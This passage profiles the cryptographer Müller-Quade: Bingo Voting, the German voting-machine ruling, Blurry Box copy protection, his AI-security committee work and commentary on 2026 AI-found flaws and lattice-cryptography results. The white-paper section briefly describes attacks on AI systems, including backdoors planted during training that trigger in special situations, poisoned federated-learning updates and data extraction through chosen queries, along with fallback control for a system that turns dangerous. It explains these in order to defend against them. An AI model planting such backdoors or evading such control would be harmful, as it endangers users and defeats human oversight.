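Students at the University of Karlsruhe used Bingo Voting in a real election from 14 to 18 January 2008. The election was a hard test, with fifteen contests. For the student parliament alone, voters could spread nine votes over 72 candidates, giving up to five to any one candidate. This required 378 dummy votes per voter, and two servers took about ten hours to generate them. After the election, the proofs took about three hours to compute and confirmed that the count was correct.

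Most students voted on paper instead. Those who used the machine complained that voting took up to fifteen minutes, partly because of a slow printer and card reader. The longest receipt filled both sides of an A4 sheet, and Henrich thinks very few people checked theirs. Many also distrusted the random number generator, a modified chip card reader. They saw it as a black box, which is a serious problem because it is the one device that must work correctly for the count to be reliable.

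Henrich later cut the amount of published data by a factor of about 100, but the 2009 Bundestag election would still have produced 723 gigabytes. He nevertheless concluded that Bingo Voting was a practical alternative to paper. The prize's founder, Horst Görtz, however, wrote in the foundation's brochure *Deutscher IT-Sicherheitspreis* (2012) that people were still discussing the idea but had not yet put it into practice.

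### The voting machine case

In the 2005 Bundestag election, about two million people were eligible to vote on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Two complaints about these machines reached the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which heard Müller-Quade as an expert in 2008. The oral hearing took place on 28 October, the day after KIT announced the prize for Bingo Voting.

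In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the court held that all essential steps of an election must be open to public scrutiny. Where officials use voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Nedap machines failed this test. The court struck down the regulation that had allowed them but did not forbid voting machines as such. Germany returned to counting paper ballots by hand.

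Bingo Voting easily passes part of the test, since anyone can compare two numbers in the booth, find their receipt on a public list and count the unused dummy votes. But these checks would not reveal it if the authority had secretly given A six dummy votes and B four, in which case the five votes in the example would have produced a result of four to one. Only the proof of equal numbers rules this out, and the proofs for the receipts are needed to rule out invented dummies. Voters need software to check either kind of proof, and expert knowledge to judge the software. Gat reads the judgment as effectively excluding all systems that depend on complex cryptography. That seems right given the wording of the standard, and it means that Bingo Voting does not meet it.

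The best defence is that people who vote on paper also rely on others. Henrich points out that nobody can watch more than one polling station all day, and that hand counts contain errors. With Bingo Voting, any party or association could write its own program to check the whole election. But a voter who sends a friend to watch a paper count can understand what the friend reports, whereas with Bingo Voting the voter has to take a cryptographer's word that a proof is valid.

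Henrich also observed that nobody had carried out a full formal security analysis of the paper election. Müller-Quade returned to this gap with Nemes, Schwerdt, Achenbach and Löwe in *And Paper-Based is Better?* (2021), on making classic and cryptographic voting schemes comparable. Asking for the same scrutiny of both is fair. A comparison might well favour cryptography on security, but it would not settle the constitutional question, because the court's standard concerns who can check an election as well as how hard it is to rig. Henrich called the interpretation of the judgment the biggest unknown in Bingo Voting's prospects in Germany.

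### How Blurry Box stops a copier

Makers of expensive software often sell it with a dongle, a small device that holds a secret key, and the program runs only while the dongle is plugged into the computer. If the dongle decrypts the whole program at the start, someone can copy the decrypted version from the computer's memory and run it without the dongle. To prevent this, many protection systems rely on keeping their methods secret.

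Blurry Box, which KIT and the FZI developed with Wibu-Systems, follows Kerckhoffs's principle instead. This is the rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Müller-Quade said in KIT's *German IT Security Prize Goes to Karlsruhe* (2014) that experts could therefore discuss the method publicly and develop it further while customers were already using it. Wibu-Systems describes a series of measures that work together:

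- The protection tool makes several copies of important functions in the program and modifies each so that it works only for certain inputs.
- It encrypts these variants with a key that stays in the dongle.
- While the program runs, it selects the variant that fits the current input, and the dongle releases only that one.
- The tool also adds traps, which are encrypted pieces of code that the genuine program never calls. If a copier asks the dongle to decrypt one, the dongle locks.
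- Delays keep a copier from decrypting large numbers of pieces quickly.

A program that calculates loads on bridges might have one variant for spans up to 20 metres, another for 20 to 50 and a third for anything longer. A copier who records what the dongle releases while the program calculates short bridges gets only the first variant, so the copy fails when someone enters a long bridge. Using the dongle to decrypt everything in the file is risky because some of the encrypted pieces are traps. If 100 of 1,000 pieces are traps, a copier who picks 20 at random has only about a 12 percent chance of avoiding them all. The copier therefore has to use the program in every way that a real customer might, which takes time and knowledge of bridges.

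Blurry Box is meant to make copying a program harder than rewriting it from scratch. Eric Bodden, whose team came second in 2014, called it "the first provably secure software-protection dongle" in *SPLlift awarded the IT-Sicherheitspreis (2nd place)*. According to Silicon Trust's *Wibu bags prestigious German IT security award for new Blurry Box* (2014), its security depends on the functional design of the protected program as well as the secrecy of the key. The method does little to protect a function that adds 19 percent tax to a price, because a copier who has seen one variant can guess the others.

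### The hacking contest

In April 2017 Wibu-Systems invited hackers worldwide to break the protection. Under the rules in HGI's *50.000 Euro for hacking the Blurry Box from WIBU-Systems*, registered participants had three weeks from 15 May to modify a computer game so that it ran without its dongle. The prize money totalled €50,000. The jury consisted of three outside professors of IT security, Thorsten Holz, Christof Paar and Norbert Pohlmann. According to Computable, players of the game travelled through Germany on a budget and answered about ten multiple-choice questions, and correct answers increased the budget.

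None of the 315 participants succeeded. Two submitted incorrect solutions and each received a voluntary payment of €1,000, according to Silicon Trust's *Hackers fail to crack Wibu-Systems' new encryption scheme Blurry Box* (2017).

A successful attack would have proved that the protection had a flaw. The failure of 315 people is weaker evidence that it was secure, since nobody knows how many of them were skilled or worked on it seriously. It does suggest that an interested hacker could not find and exploit a flaw within three weeks. But someone who wants to copy valuable industrial software can spend a year on it and may gain far more than €50,000. The outside jury made the verdict on the submissions credible, but the vendor had chosen the target and the time limit.

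The contest also did not test Blurry Box alone, because Wibu-Systems had combined it with the anti-debugging and obfuscation methods of its product CodeMeter, which make a program harder to observe and understand. Some participants may have failed because of those layers, so the result is weak evidence that the method itself satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Wibu-Systems, whose supervisory board Müller-Quade joined in 2026, made a stronger claim. Its blog post *Taking encryption protections to the next level* concedes that no software protection is 100 percent secure, but states a few lines later that the contest had "proven" Blurry Box "unbreakable".

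## How he came to write on AI security, and what he has argued

Müller-Quade's publications on AI security come mainly from a committee post. Germany's research ministry founded Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for self-learning systems") in 2017, at the suggestion of acatech and an expert forum on autonomous systems. By 2019 it had about 200 members, who work in groups and draft recommendations. According to its *Patientendaten schützen, Diagnosen verbessern* (2020), the platform wants to be an independent broker in the public debate and to make Germany a leading supplier of AI. Those aims can conflict when the platform has to say how dangerous a technology is.

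He has led working group 3 since 2018. In 2019 and 2020 it was called "IT Security, Privacy, Legal and Ethical Framework", and later "IT-Security and Privacy". Plattform Lernende Systeme's *IT Security* lists Peter Rost of the security company secunet as joint head.

### Training a network on secret data

According to KIT's profile, his research group has also worked with the software company SAP on a protocol for training a neural network on several parties' data while keeping each party's data secret from the others, in a project called "Secure Federated Machine Learning".

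A neural network contains a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors on example data. Suppose three hospitals want to train a tumour detector together but may not exchange their scans. In federated learning, the scans stay where they are:

1. All three hospitals start with the same weights.
2. Each hospital calculates from its own scans how every weight should change. For a weight of 0.50, the three results might be +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03.
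3. The hospitals average the changes, which gives +0.02, and set the weight to 0.52.
4. They repeat this over many rounds.

The changes in step 2 can reveal something about the scans used to compute them. But the hospitals need only the sum, 0.06, which they can compute with secure multi-party computation (MPC) by splitting their numbers into random shares, as Alice, Bob and Carol did.

This protects the scans during training, but it does not stop a dishonest hospital from submitting harmful changes, which are harder to spot when nobody can see the individual contributions. Someone might also extract patient data from the finished network through carefully chosen queries. Müller-Quade's working group described both kinds of attack in 2019.

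### The white paper of April 2019

Müller-Quade and seven co-authors wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* for that year's Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair. Three worked at universities, four for companies (Giesecke+Devrient, Infineon, Rohde & Schwarz and Deutsche Telekom), and one, Werner Schindler, for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The paper gives the group's shared view, and some of its advice, such as telling large firms to buy attack detection systems with AI functions, suited companies that sell security products. It also predates today's language models, and classes every AI system of the time as "weak AI", able to solve problems only in limited contexts such as speech or image recognition.

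One of the paper's three main parts covers defence, mostly the detection of intruders in a network. Conventional software compares events with a list of known attacks and misses new ones. A learning system builds a model of normal traffic and reports deviations, such as an office computer sending out gigabytes at three in the morning, which might be a theft or a backup. Müller-Quade and his co-authors wrote that AI could recognise abnormal activity but not whether it was malicious, so a human analyst had to decide. They expected AI to ease the shortage of security specialists for a while, but warned companies against relying on cheap AI products as a lasting substitute for staff.

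The part on dual use describes how attackers could use the same methods to write deceptive emails tailored to each victim, imitate voices and typing patterns, and search software for flaws. They could also buy the defenders' products and train malware against them in a laboratory until it passed as normal traffic.

The last part covers attacks on AI systems themselves, in three classes:

- **Attacks on the prediction** feed manipulated input to a finished system. Researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a vehicle's learning system no longer recognised it correctly.
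- **Attacks during learning** tamper with the training. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes a car steer the wrong way, but only in special situations.
- **Attacks on privacy** extract information through cleverly chosen queries. Attackers could infer patients' genetic traits from a system that calculates drug doses.

The authors wanted AI systems to have a "technical fallback level" (the term in the English summary, *Artificial Intelligence and IT Security*) that would take over after a malfunction or an attack, or if the system itself behaved dangerously. They also wanted researchers to develop tests that generate unusual inputs automatically, because checking normal operation does not reveal how a system responds to a doctored stop sign.

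The paper suggests, in a single cautious sentence, that provable security "could" also be applied to AI. The English summary translates the term as "demonstrable security", which hides the link to cryptography. Applying it to AI is hard because a proof needs a precise goal. Cryptographers can define what it means for three hospitals to learn nothing but a sum, but nobody has a comparable definition of "recognises every stop sign", which would have to cover dirt, snow, stickers and anything else that may appear on a road. A proof can cover a narrower goal, such as showing that changing a few pixels never changes the answer, but its model may then leave out stickers, much as the proof for the bank card's chip left out the magnetic stripe.

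Müller-Quade was more pointed than the paper when he commented on it in acatech's *The race in IT security* (2019): "AI is sparking a new race between attackers and defenders in IT security". He urged companies and authorities to build up skills quickly, and wanted better training for IT specialists to help them stay a step ahead.

### Medicine, misuse and human control

In April 2020 the working group applied these ideas to medicine. Müller-Quade called data the "Achilles' heel" of medical AI because the systems need a lot of it and false training data can lead to wrong diagnoses. The group recommended independent certification, regular checks by a neutral committee and a legal duty on manufacturers to repair defects. A doctor would need a professional ID card, as well as the patient's health card and PIN, to open the patient's data. If the patient forgot the PIN, a minimal mode would keep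 the card's most important functions available.

He also argued that electronic patient records, which he considered a basic requirement for such systems, should include allergies, diets and physiotherapy. This would make the data more useful but also more attractive to steal. More people would have a reason to look at the records, and he wanted to limit what each of them could see and for how long.

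Working group 3 and the platform's group on hostile environments later led a paper on deliberate misuse, acatech's *Protecting AI Systems, Preventing Misuse*. It gives scenarios from health, leisure, transport and work, each with a worst-case and a best-case ending, so that developers can see which protective measure leads to the better one.

Müller-Quade appears to have made no public statement about AI systems escaping human control. The closest material is a demand on the platform's IT security page that people be able to "regain safe control" of a learning system, and the fallback level in his group's 2019 paper, which is meant partly for a system that becomes dangerous by itself. In both, control is an engineering requirement, like an emergency brake.

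The 2019 paper also calls the human the last authority on decisions, but warns that people may trust the AI blindly when a situation is too complex for them. acatech's announcement put the first point more firmly, saying that the ultimate authority should always rest with a human being. The paper's warning is more useful, because an analyst who approves every suggestion for lack of time to check them is still formally in charge but contributes nothing to security.

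### Are attackers still behind?

The 2019 paper described attackers as "im Hintertreffen", or lagging, in the widespread use of AI. It said that building an AI system for attacks took computing power, large data sets, expertise and money, so only states and well-funded criminal organisations were likely to manage it. It advised readers not to exaggerate the threat.

By April 2026 a general-purpose model could do much of this work. The online platform of a security trade fair, it-sa 365 (2026), reported that Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, had combined several unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system into an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also reported that the model had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reported that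 BSI expected significant consequences for the threat situation.

The 2019 paper had foreseen the use of AI to find flaws, including with tools made for other purposes. But its reasons for expecting attackers to lag no longer held, because anyone with access to such a model can use it without the data or expertise to build one. Anthropic at first gave access to selected defenders, including Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so the defenders may still have been ahead that spring. Their lead depended on Anthropic's decision about access and on how fast everyone else could install repairs. The 2019 paper had already pointed out that companies often install updates late, and that many old industrial systems cannot be updated at all.

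Two of those authors, Thorsten Holz and Konrad Rieck, discussed Mythos at a press briefing in May 2026. One panellist argued in Science Media Center Germany's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit* (2026) that finding flaws is good in principle because the AI did not create them and each one found is potentially one fewer, which is true of flaws that someone can repair.

### The lattice results of November 2026

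Müller-Quade's most prominent comment on AI so far was about a mathematical problem on which much of the world's encryption depends. Software flaws can usually be fixed, but such a problem is harder to replace.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attackers with quantum computers. Müller-Quade had explained the need for it on 18 September 2026 in a talk to the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians, summarised in KASTEL's *Jörn Müller-Quade about quantum computers and cryptography*. The main standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that browsers such as Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM, and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

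In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA encryption. Anthropic's actual result, published on 30 November, was a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased Claude model, for certain versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are the compact variants of learning with errors (LWE) that underlie the new standards.

Plain LWE uses fresh random coefficients in every equation. Ring-LWE reuses them. With the secret numbers 4 and 7, the coefficients 5 and 3, and arithmetic modulo 23, the two equations are, before the errors,

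5·4 − 3·7 = 22 and 3·4 + 5·7 = 1.

The same two coefficients appear in both, in a different order and with one sign changed. For n equations with n unknowns, Ring-LWE therefore needs n random numbers instead of n², which makes keys much smaller. Module-LWE works with k blocks of n unknowns each. The new algorithm exploits the regular pattern within the blocks.

For a fixed k, its running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning n raised to a power that grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. That is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, but it is a poor guide to any particular key length. In an invented example, an older attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 20·(log₂ n)².

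| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack beats older ones only at sizes that nobody uses. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks would need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical.

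It is less clear how long this margin will last. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, reports two views. The cryptographer Chris Peikert notes that the computing resources needed for the attack grow faster than exponentially with k, and thinks a practical attack would need new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that k is only 2 in the smallest version of ML-KEM, so its safety rests mainly on an enormous constant factor, and researchers have often shrunk such factors. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make real schemes easier to break.

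The episode strengthened the case for plain LWE. Anthropic found no better attack on it, and some of its other results support the theory behind it. Müller-Quade's 2013 theorem with Döttling concerns plain LWE, so the new algorithm does not affect it.

### Emergency plans, fallbacks and hybrids

Müller-Quade called the speculation about RSA false in a statement of 1 December, published in *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung* (2026), a collection of expert statements for journalists from the Science Media Center Germany. He said that Module-LWE and Ring-LWE are easier for quantum computers to solve than people had thought, but that the attacks bring an advantage only at very large key lengths and threaten no scheme in use. He added that many more results might follow, and that some of the proposed schemes may not be secure against quantum computers.

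He was more worried that someone might break a widely used scheme without warning. He expected this to cause chaos and mistrust, since people trust websites, payments and software updates only because cryptography protects them. He wants work on emergency plans to begin at once because AI now achieves in days what used to take years.

That last argument has some support. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had reported in July that the company's researchers, using Mythos, had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, but within five months researchers had now weakened one post-quantum candidate and questioned the foundations of two standards.

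As a fallback, Müller-Quade proposes symmetric cryptography and signatures based on hash functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In a very simple signature of this kind, Alice picks two random numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no", and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", she reveals the first number, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published value. To forge a "no", an attacker would have to reverse the hash function. Each pair works only once, so practical schemes combine many pairs.

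These signatures do not rely on lattices or factoring, and they could keep software updates trustworthy in an emergency. But symmetric encryption cannot fully replace ML-KEM, because both sides must already share a key. A bank could send its customers keys by post, but a shopper visiting an unfamiliar website would need a central service that both sides trust. This is consistent with Müller-Quade's position, since he claimed only that emergency solutions could preserve part of the trust.

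He also wants to combine different encryption schemes, as BSI has long recommended. In such a hybrid, two computers agree on one key with an older scheme and on another with ML-KEM, then mix both into the key that encrypts the connection, so an attacker has to break both schemes. But a large quantum computer would break the older scheme, as Cornelißen notes, and security would then depend on ML-KEM alone. The usual combination therefore helps least against a better quantum attack on Module-LWE, the possibility that the lattice results raise. To survive such an attack, a hybrid needs at least one post-quantum scheme that does not use structured lattices. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations. FrodoKEM, which relies on plain LWE, is one candidate. BSI considers it the more conservative choice, though it is less efficient.

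His last demand is crypto-agility, the ability to quickly replace a cryptographic scheme in running systems. This requires organisations to know which schemes they use and where, including in old devices and purchased software. Replacing a scheme protects only future messages, since an attacker may already have recorded earlier ones. Long-lived secrets therefore need a good hybrid scheme from the start.

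Tibor Jager, professor of IT security and cryptography in Wuppertal, saw "no new need for action" in the same collection. He argued that the attack would take too long even on a suitable quantum computer, and that the move to post-quantum schemes should continue as planned. Like Müller-Quade, he recommended hybrid schemes and crypto-agility, so the two disagree mainly about whether the results require anything beyond existing plans.

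Jager's advice is right for anyone deciding what to install now. Ryan also tells operators to do nothing for now, since a hasty change of keys or schemes is more likely to expose data than the new algorithm is. Müller-Quade's emergency plans are compatible with this advice, because people can work out what would replace ML-KEM without switching it off. The plans are worth having even if a break is unlikely, since a plan for replacing signatures on software updates is of little use if people start writing it after they can no longer trust the updates.

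A day after his statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing new results from AI companies. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies that joined the call. CIRG supports the move because quantum computers could break the older schemes with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. But a faster move will make more systems depend on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so CIRG wants standards bodies to approve alternatives with different designs, even if they are less efficient.
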